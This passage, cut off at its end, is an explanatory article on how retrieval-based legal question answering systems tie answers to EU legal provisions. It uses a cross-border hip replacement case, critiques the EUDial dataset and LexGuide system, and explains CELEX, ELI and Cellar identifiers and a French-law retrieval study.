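# Question answering over official legal texts: keeping answers tied to the provisions they rest on

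## What makes a legal answer attributable

Legal question answering is the use of software to answer questions about the law asked in ordinary language. Most current systems search a collection of legal texts, then have a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, write an answer from the results. Lawyers use these systems for research, and public bodies have started to offer them to everyone else. The EU's Publications Office, for instance, runs Publio, a virtual assistant for EU law. Few people outside the legal profession could find the right paragraph on EUR-Lex, the official website for EU law, which holds around 865,000 legal documents for the years 1990 to 2025, according to *From Answers to Guidance* (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025).

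Someone who gets an answer from a legal question answering system may have to argue from it with an official who knows the rules. They would need to cite a provision, because a chatbot's paraphrase carries no weight with the official. A provision is the smallest citable unit of a legal text that states a rule, such as an article, a paragraph or a point in an annex. Attribution is the link from a statement in an answer to a source that supports it. To judge that link, a reader also needs the source's provenance, meaning where the text came from, which version it is, and how it reached the answer.

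### Retrieval-augmented generation in outline

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, pieces that it will index and retrieve as single units. It turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that chunks about similar things get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system goes through three steps:

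1. It turns the question into a vector as well and retrieves the chunks whose vectors lie closest, perhaps ten of them.
2. It adds those chunks to the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.
3. The model generates the answer, word by word.

RAG reduces made-up content when the search finds relevant material. But no step in this sequence checks the finished answer against the passages. The model can still draw on its training, merge two rules into one, or attach a citation to the sentence next to the one it supports.

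The search can also go wrong, because it ranks chunks by their similarity to the question, and a passage can closely resemble a question without being the law that governs it. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a survey from Brazil's Federal Senate, treats this mismatch as central to the problem. Whether an answer is legally correct depends on which rule was in force on a given date, where it sits in the legal hierarchy and which institution's act put it there, and a similarity score measures none of that. De Martim argues that RAG has changed the typical error from inventing citations outright to citing real documents that are out of date or stripped of their context. This diagnosis rests on theory and other people's studies, as the survey includes no benchmark of its own.

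Chunking can separate part of a provision from the rule it depends on. Legal drafters often put the rule in an opening line and list the cases beneath it. De Martim gives the example of an item in the Brazilian constitution that names religious bodies and temples. The prohibition concerning them and the authorities it binds appear in the lines above, so a chunk containing only the item leaves out the rule.

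An answer is grounded when the retrieved passages support it. Whether those passages state the law correctly is a separate question.

### A citizen asks about treatment abroad

A woman who needs a hip replacement would rather have it in another EU country than wait at home, and she wants to know whether her health insurance will pay.

Citizens often ask the European Parliament about getting healthcare in another EU country. Its Citizens' Enquiries Unit (AskEP), which publishes answers to questions from the public, covered the subject on 1 April 2025 in the European Parliament's blog post *What is the EU doing to help people access healthcare* (2025). Chouhan and Gertz use the same post to illustrate their dataset of AskEP dialogues. AskEP gave two options for planned care. The insurer can cover the costs directly, at the rates that apply to residents of the country of treatment, but only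 for public healthcare and with prior authorisation on a form called S2. Or the patient can pay first and claim the money back. This second option also covers private providers, but only for treatment the patient is entitled to at home, and only up to what it costs there.

Each option rests on a different EU act. The S2 route comes from Regulation (EC) No 883/2004, on the coordination of social security systems. Its Article 20 appears in the Court of Justice of the EU's *AF v Guvernul României and Others* (2025), a judgment on this kind of claim. Under Article 20(1), an insured person who travels to another member state to receive treatment must seek authorisation from the institution that insures her. Under Article 20(2), the institution must grant it if the law of her home country covers the treatment and she cannot get it there within a medically justifiable time. Article 19 uses much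 of the same vocabulary but concerns care that becomes necessary during a stay, such as treatment for a leg broken on holiday.

The pay-first route comes from the EU directive on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare, which EUR-Lex publishes with its amendments as *Directive 2011/24/EU* (2011). Article 7(1) obliges the home country to reimburse treatment abroad that it would have covered at home. Article 7(4) caps reimbursement at the home rate or the actual cost, whichever is lower, though the country may choose to pay more than the home rate. Article 7(8) allows the country to require prior authorisation only in the cases set out in Article 8.

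Those exceptions matter for a hip replacement. Article 8(2) lets a country require authorisation for care that is subject to planning requirements and involves either at least one night in hospital or highly specialised and costly equipment. A country can also require it for treatments that carry a particular risk and for providers who raise serious concerns about quality or safety. So the woman may need authorisation even if she pays first, but AskEP mentioned it only for the S2 route.

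The Directive alone does not settle whether she needs authorisation. Article 8(1) lets each country decide whether to have a system of authorisation, and Article 8(7) requires the country to publish which treatments that system covers. A complete answer would therefore refer her to her own country's rules or to its national contact point, an office that every member state must designate for such questions under Article 6.

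She also cannot combine the two routes. The Court of Justice held in *AF* that either the Regulation or the Directive applies to any one treatment, depending on the patient's choice, and that the home country must advise her about that choice. If she asks for authorisation and meets the Regulation's conditions, Article 8(3) of the Directive makes the Regulation the default unless she requests otherwise.

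### Which of these texts bind

A search for "planned treatment abroad" may return a regulation, a judgment, a ministry leaflet and a blog post. The table ranks the texts that an answer about EU law may rest on. TFEU is the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Official Journal is the EU's official gazette.

| Kind of text | In the healthcare example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
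| Treaties | Article 56 TFEU, on the freedom to provide services | Yes, and the acts below must comply with them |
| Regulations, as published in the Official Journal | Regulation 883/2004 | Yes, directly in every member state |
| Directives, as published in the Official Journal | Directive 2011/24/EU | Yes, on member states, which must achieve the result through national law |
| Judgments of the Court of Justice | *AF*, Case C-489/23 | Yes, on what the texts above mean |
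| Consolidated texts | The Directive with its amendments merged in, as of 12 January 2025 | No |
| Official summaries | EUR-Lex's short summaries of legislation | No |
| Guidance | Web pages and leaflets from the Commission and health ministries | No |
| Blog posts | AskEP's post of 1 April 2025 | No |

Regulations and directives have equal rank but apply to citizens differently. The woman can rely on the Regulation directly, whereas a claim based on the Directive will normally depend on the national law that implements it, so the system must find that law too. Judgments appear below the treaties and acts in the table, but they interpret those texts. Where the Court has ruled on an article, its interpretation therefore prevails over a layperson's or a language model's reading of the wording alone.

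Consolidated texts complicate attribution. EUR-Lex heads the consolidated Directive with a notice that it is a documentation tool with no legal effect, and that the authentic versions are in the Official Journal. Most people should still read the consolidated version, because the Official Journal publishes the 2011 Directive and its three later amendments as four separate documents. A system can therefore show the consolidated wording and link to the published acts behind it.

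Treaties, acts and judgments are primary sources. Summaries, guidance and blog posts are explanatory sources, which describe the law but have no legal force, even when an official body writes them. Some also leave out much more than others. A European Commission overview page describes a right to healthcare in any EU country with reimbursement from home, and refers to the Directive for the conditions. An Italian Ministry of Health leaflet distinguishes the S2 route from the pay-first route and advises patients to ask their national contact point about reimbursement rates to avoid unexpected costs.

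### Five failures

The simplest failure is an answer with no source. "You can have the operation abroad and claim the cost back" is roughly true, but the woman cannot tell that from the answer. She can at least see that the source is missing.

An invented source is worse, because it looks like evidence. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that included precedents invented by a chatbot. De Martim lists similar incidents in the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil. In the healthcare case, an answer might cite "Article 8(9) of Directive 2011/24/EU", which does not exist because Article 8 stops at paragraph 7. A reader can find this kind of error in seconds by checking the official text.

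A citation is misgrounded when the source is real but does not support the statement attached to it. Looking up the source to confirm that it exists does not reveal this error. For example, a system might tell the woman that she is entitled to her hip replacement abroad and cite Article 19 of the Regulation, which concerns care that becomes necessary during a stay. Or it might cite Article 7(8) of the Directive for the claim that she needs no authorisation, but omit the exception stated in the same sentence of that provision. To catch either error, someone has to read the provision and test for entailment, which means asking whether anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement.

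An answer can also rest on a superseded version of the text. The UK government's legislation website carries a copy of the same act, *Directive 2011/24/EU* (2011), with no amendments applied since the end of 2020. Articles 7 and 8 in that copy are still current only because the EU has not changed them since 2011. Anyone who relied on the copy for Article 15 would quote an article that a 2021 EU regulation has deleted.

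Article 20 of Regulation 883/2004 is undergoing such a change. Parliament adopted an amending text (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) in July 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 28 September (Council of the EU, *Social security coordination*, 2026). The amendment rewords Article 20(1) so that the duty to seek authorisation applies to medical care, which the new text defines separately from long-term care. Both wordings cover a hip replacement, but the answer may differ between them for a patient who travels for long-term care.

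An EU act can enter into force on one date and apply from a later one, so knowing that an act has been adopted is not enough to decide which wording to quote. *La Unión Europea introduce nuevas reglas de Seguridad Social para el desplazamiento* (2026), a note by the law firm Garrigues on what is evidently the same act, gives 2 November 2028 as the start of the new rules for posted workers. For any provision, a system has to find the point-in-time version, which is the wording in force on the date that matters to the person asking.

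The hardest failure to notice is a correct citation to an explanatory source that gives an incomplete account of the law. Suppose the woman asks whether she needs authorisation if she pays first, and the system retrieves only AskEP's post. It would naturally reply that authorisation belongs to the S2 route and that she can simply pay and claim. That answer would closely follow an official post and link to it correctly, but it would be wrong in a country that uses Article 8(2) to require authorisation for overnight hospital care. The post contains nothing false, but it is a short text for the general public and omits this condition. The error arises because the system treats the post as the whole law.

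A strict checker might object that the post's silence does not entail "no authorisation needed", but the answer would pass looser tests. For example, Chouhan and Gertz measure groundedness as the share of an answer's sentences that overlap with the retrieved passages. An answer assembled from AskEP's sentences would score very well on that measure without mentioning Article 8(2).

Citing only primary sources would remove this last failure, but an answer can be grounded in a primary source and still be wrong. In *AF*, a patient insured in Romania paid €13,069 for prostate surgery at a German clinic in 2018. His health insurance fund refused to reimburse him, partly because he had no hospitalisation document from a doctor in the Romanian public system. Article 7(7) of the Directive lets a country apply its domestic conditions to claims for treatment abroad, including an assessment by a professional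 from the national system. The Court accepted that, on its wording, the paragraph permits such a requirement in principle. But it also prohibits unjustified obstacles to free movement, and the Court held that the Romanian condition was one. Reimbursement at Romanian rates already protected the public budget, and Romania could have accepted equivalent certificates from other doctors. A system that retrieved Article 7(7) without the judgment could cite the current, binding text, report accurately what it permits, and still wrongly tell a patient in AF's position that the insurer was right to refuse.

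## Turning the European Parliament's explanatory posts into sourced dialogues

AskEP's posts can mislead a question-answering system even when they contain no errors, but they are attractive as sources because they deal with questions that people actually send in, are much shorter than legislation, and link to further material. In October 2025, Chouhan and Gertz, data science researchers at Heidelberg University, published a dataset, EUDial, and a dialogue system, LexGuide, both built on these posts. EUDial consists of conversations that a language model wrote from 204 posts. LexGuide searches the pages that the posts link to, uses them to answer a question, and then suggests what to ask next.

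Chouhan and Gertz write that the links give every turn of an EUDial conversation "verifiable legal grounding". Whether they do depends on where the links lead and whether a reader can tell which link supports which statement.

### What AskEP publishes

AskEP mostly answers letters and messages. In 2025 it received 10,184 individual enquiries and 8,809 messages from organised campaigns (European Parliament, 2026). Since 2014 the unit has also published a selection of its answers on the European Parliamentary Research Service blog for others with the same questions. *EP answers* (European Parliament, 2015) describes subjects ranging from trade agreements and the conflict between Ukraine and Russia to pension rights.

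Many of these subjects involve no rule that a citizen could invoke. In 2025 people most often wrote about how the Parliament works, about citizens' rights and justice, and about foreign affairs. A good answer about the Parliament's position on Gaza may not need a legal provision, whereas an answer about reimbursement for surgery needs one.

AskEP is also limited as a legal source. Its contact page, the European Parliament's *Write to us*, states that it cannot give legal advice or interpret legislation. A disclaimer below one of its letters, in the European Parliament's *Citizens' Enquiry Service*, adds that its information is not legally binding. So if an answer depends on how to read an exception, AskEP can describe the general rule and refer the person to the right authority, but it cannot settle how to read it.

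### From a post to a dialogue

To build EUDial, Chouhan and Gertz collected posts from January 2014 to July 2025 and processed each one in three steps:

1. A program copies the post and divides it into sections, each with a heading and a text. It keeps the publication date, the subject tags and the hyperlinks, and records which section each link came from.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the title and opening paragraph and infers the question that the post answers.
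3. The same model receives that question and the sections, and writes a conversation between a citizen and the research service. Each reply summarises one section and ends by offering the next.

For the post on healthcare abroad, the citizen opens with the question in the title. The first reply summarises the introduction, and later replies cover planned treatment, emergencies, organ donation, health data and EU funding, in the same order as the post. The 204 conversations contain 880 turns, an average of 4.3 each. A turn consists of a message from the citizen, the reply and the follow-up question. Generating everything took about 45 minutes and cost $0.11.

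No real citizen takes part in the dialogues. The model infers the opening questions from titles and introductions, and the simulated citizen accepts every suggestion. Chouhan and Gertz acknowledge that the dataset therefore has no examples of people who decline, change the subject or leave. EUDial can test whether a system covers a planned set of topics, but not what happens when someone who asked about a hip replacement has no interest in organ donation.

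The prompt for the third step limits each reply to 60 words and requires the model to paraphrase with different vocabulary, without reusing phrases from the post. The replies average about 40 words, while the sections average 155 and the longest section has 772.

Legal conditions are easy to lose in that much compression. The prompt includes a sample conversation, based on the healthcare post, for the model to imitate. The sample reply on planned treatment mentions both ways of paying, but explains only that the provider and the authorisation process determine which one applies. It omits the limits that AskEP had set out, including the cap on how much a patient who pays first is reimbursed. Someone who read only this reply could book an expensive private operation without knowing about the cap.

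The ban on reusing phrases may also lead the model to replace terms such as "prior authorisation" and "entitled to", which have particular meanings in this area of law. AskEP has already paraphrased the legislation, so the reader gets a paraphrase of a paraphrase. Chouhan and Gertz do not report having a lawyer check the 880 turns.

The generated replies are no easier to read than the posts. They average about 24 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, compared with 26.2 for the posts. The scale is based on sentence and word length. Higher scores mean easier text, and scores below 30 count as very difficult.

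### Where the links lead

The hyperlinks in the posts connect EUDial to the law. A reply includes the heading of the section it summarises, which users of the dataset can use to find that section's links. Chouhan and Gertz collected 2,450 links, or about 12 per post, and then tried to download the linked pages.

| Stage | Links remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from the posts | 2,450 |
| After merging duplicates | 2,036 |
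| After removing social media | 1,855 |
| After removing links that returned an error | 1,420 |

The last step removed 435 of the 1,855 links tried, or about 23%. The 1,420 usable links lead to 1,329 web pages and 91 PDF documents.

The loss rate is only a rough measure of how many sources have disappeared. Some websites block automated programs and others are down briefly, so a person with a browser might still reach some of the 435 pages. But a link that opens without an error may lead to a page whose owner has since rewritten it. Chouhan and Gertz do not break the errors down by cause or by the age of the post, so their figures do not show whether older posts have lost more of their sources.

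Chouhan and Gertz describe all 2,450 links as legal sources, but 181 of the unique ones led to social media, and many of the others probably lead to something other than law. The answers in the European Parliament's *Topics of interest* (2014), an AskEP post from February of that year, consist almost entirely of links. Judging by their labels, none of the 22 links leads to a legal act. Under genetically modified organisms, for example, AskEP listed press releases, an interview with a member of the Parliament and two explanatory pages from the Commission. Chouhan and Gertz do not list their 204 posts in the paper, so this one may not be among them, but it comes from the same blog and period.

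### An old post about changing the clocks

The European Parliament's *Summer time* (2014), which AskEP published on 1 April, comes closer to the law. It refers to a directive, a 2007 Commission report, two petitions and several parliamentary questions. Only the directive contains the rule. The other documents are part of the debate about the rule, so a working link to them would not take a reader to a provision.

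AskEP named the directive but no article, and it did not state when the clocks change. To find out, a reader has to open the legal text, which is still available twelve years later. EUR-Lex publishes the European Union's *Directive 2000/84/EC* (2001) under the number that AskEP gave and marks it as in force. The act fills two pages of the Official Journal, so the right article is quick to find. Summer time starts at 1 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time on the last Sunday in March and ends at the same hour on the last Sunday in October, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Summer-time arrangements*. The directive's number is the most durable part of the post, because a reader can search for it even if the link fails.

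The post's account of the politics has lasted less well. AskEP ended that account by quoting the Commission, which said it "does not currently plan any revision". AskEP published almost the same text again that October as *Fall back* (European Parliament, 2014). A year later, it reported in *Changing of the clocks from summertime to wintertime* (European Parliament, 2015) that the Commission still did not intend to change or repeal the directive. It published two more versions in March and October 2017, labelling the second as an update of the first (European Parliament, 2017).

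In September 2018 the Commission proposed to repeal the directive and end the clock changes from 1 April 2019. AskEP explained the proposal in the European Parliament's *What changes are planned to end seasonal clock changes?* (2018). EconoTimes' *EU Clock Changes Continue as Council Has Yet to Agree* (2026) reported that in late October 2026 the Council had still not agreed on a position and the directive remained in force.

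The blog therefore has at least six posts about one short directive, and several make statements about its future that are no longer true. AskEP updates an answer by publishing a new post and leaving the old one online. This works for a blog, where readers can see the date at the top, but less well for a test dataset like EUDial, where each post becomes the model answer against which Chouhan and Gertz score a system. A system that correctly mentioned the 2018 proposal would depart from a model answer based on the 2014 post. EUDial keeps the publication dates, so its users could filter out old posts, but the prompt that generates the replies contains no instruction to mention the dates.

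### How LexGuide finds an answer

LexGuide does not search AskEP's posts. It searches the text of the 1,420 linked pages, and the EUDial conversations serve only for testing. The chunks are usually one or a few sentences long, and a language model trained on EU legislation turns them into vectors. When a user asks a first question, LexGuide works as follows:

1. It retrieves 500 chunks related to the question.
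2. It groups the chunks into topics and arranges the topics in a tree, with the broadest at the top.
3. It gives a language model 10 chunks from the current topic, and the model writes the answer.
4. It picks the next topic, and the model writes a follow-up question about it.

Retrieving 500 chunks by similarity alone could produce a great deal of repetition, for instance from several press releases about the same vote. LexGuide therefore uses maximal marginal relevance, a method that selects chunks one at a time and penalises those that resemble earlier choices. In its usual form, the method scores each remaining chunk *p* for a question *q* as

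λ · sim(*p*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*p*, *s*),

where sim is the similarity between two vectors and the maximum runs over every chunk *s* already selected. The chunk with the highest score comes next. Chouhan and Gertz set λ to 0.6, which in this form gives somewhat more weight to relevance than to variety.

A clustering program then groups chunks with similar vectors, labels each group with words that are frequent in it and rare in the others, and merges related groups under broader headings. The resulting topic trees for EUDial questions had only two levels. By default, LexGuide visits all the topics on one level before going deeper.

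A user can also ignore the suggestion and ask something else. LexGuide compares the new question first with the topics it has already visited, then with the unexplored subtopics below the current one, and finally with the whole tree. If nothing is similar enough, it asks whether the user wants to change the subject. If the user does, it retrieves new chunks and builds a new tree.

Chouhan and Gertz designed this guidance for people who do not know what to ask. They argue that ordinary assistants leave such users unaware of related issues, including exceptions. The hip replacement is a good example of this problem. The most useful follow-up question for a woman who plans to pay first would be whether she will spend a night in hospital, because her country may then require authorisation. But LexGuide's tree records which chunks resemble one another, not that Article 8(2) of the Directive limits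 the rule in Article 7(8). The exception might appear as its own topic, or only as part of a large group about reimbursement. The model that writes the follow-up question also receives only the next topic's keywords and the conversation so far, so it can offer to explain something that the retrieved chunks do not cover.

Each turn in LexGuide's output consists of the user's message, the reply and the follow-up question, with no place for a citation. The program could track which pages the 10 chunks came from, but the published procedure has no step that shows this to the reader. The retrieval method also doesn't rank a directive above a press release about it.

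### What the scores measure

Chouhan and Gertz ran LexGuide on all 204 conversations, starting from the first question and continuing until it had covered every topic. They compared it with three simpler systems that search the same collection. RAG-Basic retrieves chunks and answers once. RAG-MMR adds the penalty for repetition, and ConvRAG holds a conversation with follow-up questions but has no topic tree.

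Besides groundedness, their measure of sentence overlap, Chouhan and Gertz scored the answers for completeness and relevance. Completeness is the share of the reference answer's wording that reappears in the same order in the generated answer. They used a language model to measure relevance, which is how similar the two answers are in meaning. Both scores run from 0 to 1 here.

| System | Language model | Groundedness | Completeness | Relevance |
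|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Basic | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| RAG-MMR | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| ConvRAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.7% | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| LexGuide | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| LexGuide | GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| LexGuide | Gemma 2 2B | 92.9% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

LexGuide on a fourth model, Mixtral 8x7B, reached 0.40 for completeness and 0.75 for relevance.

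Only the comparison on Llama isolates LexGuide's design, because all four systems there use the same language model. In that comparison, LexGuide is level with the simplest system on groundedness and slightly behind ConvRAG on all three measures. The best score, the 98.7% that Chouhan and Gertz emphasise in their conclusion, comes from switching to GPT-4o-mini, and they did not run the simpler systems on that model. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, which may raise its relevance score, since a model tends to phrase its answers in similar ways.

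LexGuide did slightly better on the measures its topic tree is meant to improve. Its answers covered 87.3% to 89.5% of the expected topics, against 86.6% to 87.6% for the simpler systems, and its follow-up questions were slightly more varied. When Chouhan and Gertz measured coverage by topic keywords instead, LexGuide reached 73.7% with every language model. Though they treat this consistency as evidence of robust navigation, it seems to follow from the design, because the clustering program builds the tree before the language model writes anything.

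Plain retrieval already scores 96.4% on groundedness, which leaves little room for the metric to separate good systems from mediocre ones. Groundedness also misses the errors that matter most in law. Suppose the rule in a chunk limits reimbursement to what the treatment costs at home, and the system answers that the patient will get back what the treatment costs. Almost every word of the answer overlaps with the source, but the answer omits the limit. Catching this error requires testing whether the source entails the answer.

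The readability scores look wrong. LexGuide's answers score between 92 and 99 on Flesch Reading Ease, whichever model writes them, while the reference answers score about 24. With ten-word sentences, a score of 96 requires an average of about 1.2 syllables per word, which is unlikely in text about "authorisation" and "reimbursement". Chouhan and Gertz cite the scores as evidence that lay readers can follow the answers, but do not explain the gap.

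### Checking one sentence

A reader verifying an EUDial reply about planned treatment would start from that section's links, which have labels such as "EU law" and "S2 form" in the record that Chouhan and Gertz print. The section covers two routes that rest on different acts, and the European Parliament names neither act in the post's text. To check whether a cap applies to her reimbursement, the reader would have to open the links one by one, work out which concerns the pay-first route, and then find Article 7(4) in the Directive. If the link she needs is among the 23% of links that failed, the reply doesn't include an act or article she could search for instead.

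Chouhan and Gertz compare EUDial with three other dialogue datasets and credit only EUDial with attribution, by which they mean that its responses rest on external sources. EUDial also lacks attribution by the stricter definition, which requires a link from a statement to a source that supports it. Its replies do have provenance, because each carries the heading of the section it summarises and the original text is still available for comparison. Anyone can therefore check whether GPT-4o-mini summarised AskEP fairly, which the other three datasets don't allow. The dataset gives little help in checking whether AskEP's section gives a full account of the law.

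Chouhan and Gertz make much the same distinction in their ethics statement, which describes the posts as informational texts that are neither legally binding sources nor official legal documents. The claim of legal grounding can therefore hold only where a section links to an act or a judgment, and even then the reader has to find the provision within it.

They also say they are preparing studies with legal experts and lay users to test whether the answers are faithful to the facts and whether people can navigate the conversations. As of early December 2026, neither results from those studies nor later work using EUDial appear to have been published. The language models tested were small even for 2025, and a current one would probably write better answers from the same chunks. But it would still rely on a collection that mixes press releases with directives and whose links go no deeper than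 the section.

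## How EU provisions are identified and linked

The Publications Office, which runs EUR-Lex, already assigns identifiers that could save readers of EUDial replies much of the search for the right provision. A durable link to a provision must specify the act, its version, the language and the passage. The official identifiers work well for the first three but are less reliable for locating the passage, which is what someone in a dispute with her insurer needs most.

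### One directive, two identifiers

The patients' rights directive has the CELEX number 32011L0024. EUR-Lex gives most of its documents such a number, which is the same in every language. This one has four parts:

- `3` is the sector, here legal acts.
- `2011` is the year of adoption.
- `L` is the document type, here a directive. Regulations have `R`.
- `0024` is the directive's own number.

In EUR-Lex, changing the first digit to 0 leads to consolidated versions, and changing it to 7 leads to the national measures that put a directive into national law. These measures matter for the hip replacement, because national law decides whether the woman needs authorisation. A three-letter country code follows the number, so a program can look for the measures of her own country. It may not find their text, since each country chooses whether to supply it. Slovakia became the 26th member state to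 agree to supply the text in July 2025, according to EUR-Lex (2026).

The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) of the same directive is a web address, `data.europa.eu/eli/dir/2011/24/oj`. The type of act, the year and the number follow "eli". The ending `oj` selects the text as published in the Official Journal, and replacing it with a date selects a consolidated version. The table shows how the texts that the healthcare example relies on fit into the two systems.

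| Document | CELEX number | ELI, after `data.europa.eu/eli/` |
|---|---|---|
| The Directive as published | 32011L0024 | `dir/2011/24/oj` |
| The Directive as consolidated on 12 January 2025 | 02011L0024-20250112 | `dir/2011/24/2025-01-12` |
| A Polish measure implementing it | 72011L0024POL_ and a serial number | Only from Poland's own system |
| Article 56 TFEU | 12016E056 | Under development for treaties |
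| The *AF* judgment | 62023CJ0489 | None |

Only the treaties have CELEX numbers for individual articles. The year in a judgment's CELEX number is the year the case entered the Court's register, so *AF* has 2023 in its number although the Court decided it in 2025.

Judgments have their own identifier, the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI), which the Council proposed in 2011. Its use is voluntary, and the Council of the European Union (2012) described it as complementary to ELI. An ECLI consists of the letters "ECLI", a code for the country or the EU, a code for the court, the year of the decision and a serial number, separated by colons. The ECLI for *AF* starts with `ECLI:EU:C:2025`, where C is the Court of Justice. An ECLI identifies the whole judgment, so a system citing what the Court held about Article 7(7) also has to give the paragraph number.

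### Identifiers and ordinary links

An ELI opens in a browser like any other link, but it identifies the act itself, and the Publications Office can redirect it to wherever the text is now. An ordinary address gives a page's location on a website, so a redesign can break it, as may have happened to some of the links that failed in EUDial. If an ELI's redirection failed, a reader could still search for the number in the address, as with AskEP's post on summer time.

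This works only for documents that have an identifier. Ministry leaflets and AskEP's posts have none, so a system that relies on them should keep a dated copy of each.

The same identifier can lead to different wording over time. According to the EU Publications Office's *ELI implementation overview*, an ELI that ends in neither `oj` nor a date normally opens the latest consolidated text. This suits readers who want the current rules, but an ELI with a date is necessary for recording which text an answer was based on.

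### From an identifier to the text

EUR-Lex takes its documents from Cellar, the Publications Office's store of files and metadata. Programs can use Cellar directly without a key or credits, according to Hack the Law's *EU Publications Office Cellar API data*, which was written for hackathon participants.

*Cellar data*, from the Publications Office of the EU, defines the four levels on which Cellar arranges each publication. For a directive, the work is the directive as such, an expression is the directive in one language, a manifestation is that language version in one format, and an item is the file. The CELEX number identifies the work, and the same number with `.FRA` added identifies the French expression.

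To get the text, a program goes through three steps:

1. It sends Cellar a query in SPARQL, a language for searching linked metadata, and finds the work.
2. It chooses a language and a format and gets the address of the matching file.
3. It downloads the file.

A program that already has the work's address can skip the query and specify the language and format in the headers of its download request.

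The same metadata records relations between documents, such as which acts amend a directive and which documents cite it. A query for documents that cite the patients' rights directive could find *AF*, which a search for text similar to the woman's question might miss.

Developers should test their queries before filling a collection this way. *Building Machine Learning Datasets Using the EU Cellar APIs + Knowledge Graph*, from the Publications Office of the EU, includes a sample query meant to return English PDFs of court documents. The query looks up each document's language but doesn't restrict the results to English, so it would return other languages too.

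### How far down the addresses reach

Cellar holds acts as PDFs, where an article heading is only text on a page, and in Formex, an XML format that puts a tag around each article (`ARTICLE`), numbered paragraph (`PARAG`) and subparagraph (`ALINEA`). A newer format, AKN4EU, marks the same structure and is meant for exchanging documents between EU institutions. It is the EU's version of Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for legal texts.

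EUR-Lex's *ELI for subdivisions* specification turns this structure into addresses. The exception for overnight hospital care is in Article 8(2), point (a), of the Directive, so its address would be `data.europa.eu/eli/dir/2011/24/art_8/par_2/pnt_a/oj`. The identifier inside the XML file also includes the subparagraph that contains the point (`sub_1`), so software has to treat the two forms as the same.

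Such addresses identify a provision, but as of October 2025 they still returned the full act. The EU Publications Office planned to make them lead to the right subdivision. The EUR-Lex help page *ELI* describes the extension to articles and recitals as gradual.

The specification also has gaps. An address can identify an annex but not a point within it, although annexes often contain rules. For example, the EU's 2019 regulation on fishing gear puts the conditions for electric pulse trawls in an annex. Its technical part covers only texts in the current version of Formex, which dates from May 2004. This seems to exclude the original text of Regulation 883/2004, published on 30 April 2004, but not its later consolidated versions.

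A wrong address may also appear to work. Under the specification, a link can either open the whole act at the right place or return only the fragment. If the provision does not exist, a request for the fragment should produce an error, but a request for the whole act opens it at the top. A link of this second kind to the invented "Article 8(9)" would therefore open the genuine Directive, and a program that only tested whether links open would accept it.

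So for now a system has to do the last step itself. It can split the XML into provisions, store each under its official identifier, and reject any citation whose identifier is not in the store. It can then show the provision beside the answer and link to the full act. It also needs to store the lines above each provision, because a reader who receives only "paragraph 2" cannot tell which article it comes from, a problem the specification describes for fragments.

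### When the answer and the law are in different languages

EU legislation normally exists in 24 languages. The Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that the language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them.

Suppose the woman lives in Poland and asks in Polish, but the system holds only English texts. It could find Article 8(2), translate it and cite it, but she would then take a language model's translation to her insurer even though an authentic Polish text exists. A better system would search in whichever language works best, then fetch and quote the Polish text. This is straightforward because the Polish and English versions share the same CELEX number and article addresses. The addresses always follow the English numbering, so a French "article 1 bis" becomes `art_1a`.

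A corrigendum, an official correction of a published text, may apply to only one language version or correct different articles in different languages. A system that checks a Polish answer against the English text could therefore miss an error that affects only the Polish version.

A search in the European Central Bank's section of EUR-Lex returns results only in the language of the search, according to the ECB's *EUR-Lex*. A RAG system can avoid this limit by using a model that gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, even when they are in different languages.

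### English questions about French law

Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab tested this approach on French law in autumn 2023. The task is harder than with EU law because French legislation generally has no authentic English version to quote. *Open French Law RAG* (Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti, January 2025) reports the results.

They took 841,761 entries, all marked as in force, from the French government's bulk file of legislation, and cut them into 965,129 chunks. The collection contained no judgments. They then wrote ten questions that an American without legal training might ask, such as whether a cow can count as real estate. GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered every question in English and in French, with and without retrieval, which gave 80 answers. With retrieval, the model received the four closest chunks. Queffelec, a French legal scholar, assessed the answers much as she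 would assess students' work.

| Of 40 answers each | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Completely accurate | 2 | 6 |
| Partially accurate | 35 | 27 |
| Inaccurate | 3 | 7 |
| Containing something invented | 23 | 13 |
| Logically coherent | 35 | 28 |

Retrieval reduced fabrication but produced more answers at both the top and the bottom of the accuracy scale. All eight completely accurate answers came from GPT-4. Of the 160 retrieved excerpts, 114 were irrelevant. For a question about the principles of environmental law, the system retrieved a decree on wine and an order about a recruitment exam for the forensic police, but neither the Environmental Code nor the Environmental Charter.

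Each chunk carried the official identifier of its article, so the system could trace every excerpt to its source, but this did not make the excerpts any more relevant. The official "in force" label also did not prevent the system from relying on expired rules. When asked about building a house within a kilometre of the coast, Llama 2 relied on a rule that covered places more than 15 kilometres from the coast and had applied only until the end of 2016. The label described the article as a whole, while the rule's time limit was in the article's text.

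Mukk and colleagues found that both models did slightly better when questions were in English, even though the whole collection was in French, and that retrieval narrowed the gap. They do not break down accuracy by language, so the size of the difference is unclear. Translation caused some confusion. GPT-4 once translated *arrêté ministériel*, a ministerial order, as "decree", which is a different kind of legal text in France, so an English speaker trying to find the source could look for the wrong text.

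The experiment used ten questions, one assessor and models from 2023, so it cannot show how often a current system would be wrong. It does show that people who ask in English because they cannot read French also cannot check the French provision, however exact the link, and better models will not change this. These readers need the original passage beside a translation, and perhaps help from someone who knows French law.

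### Official interfaces and AI connectors

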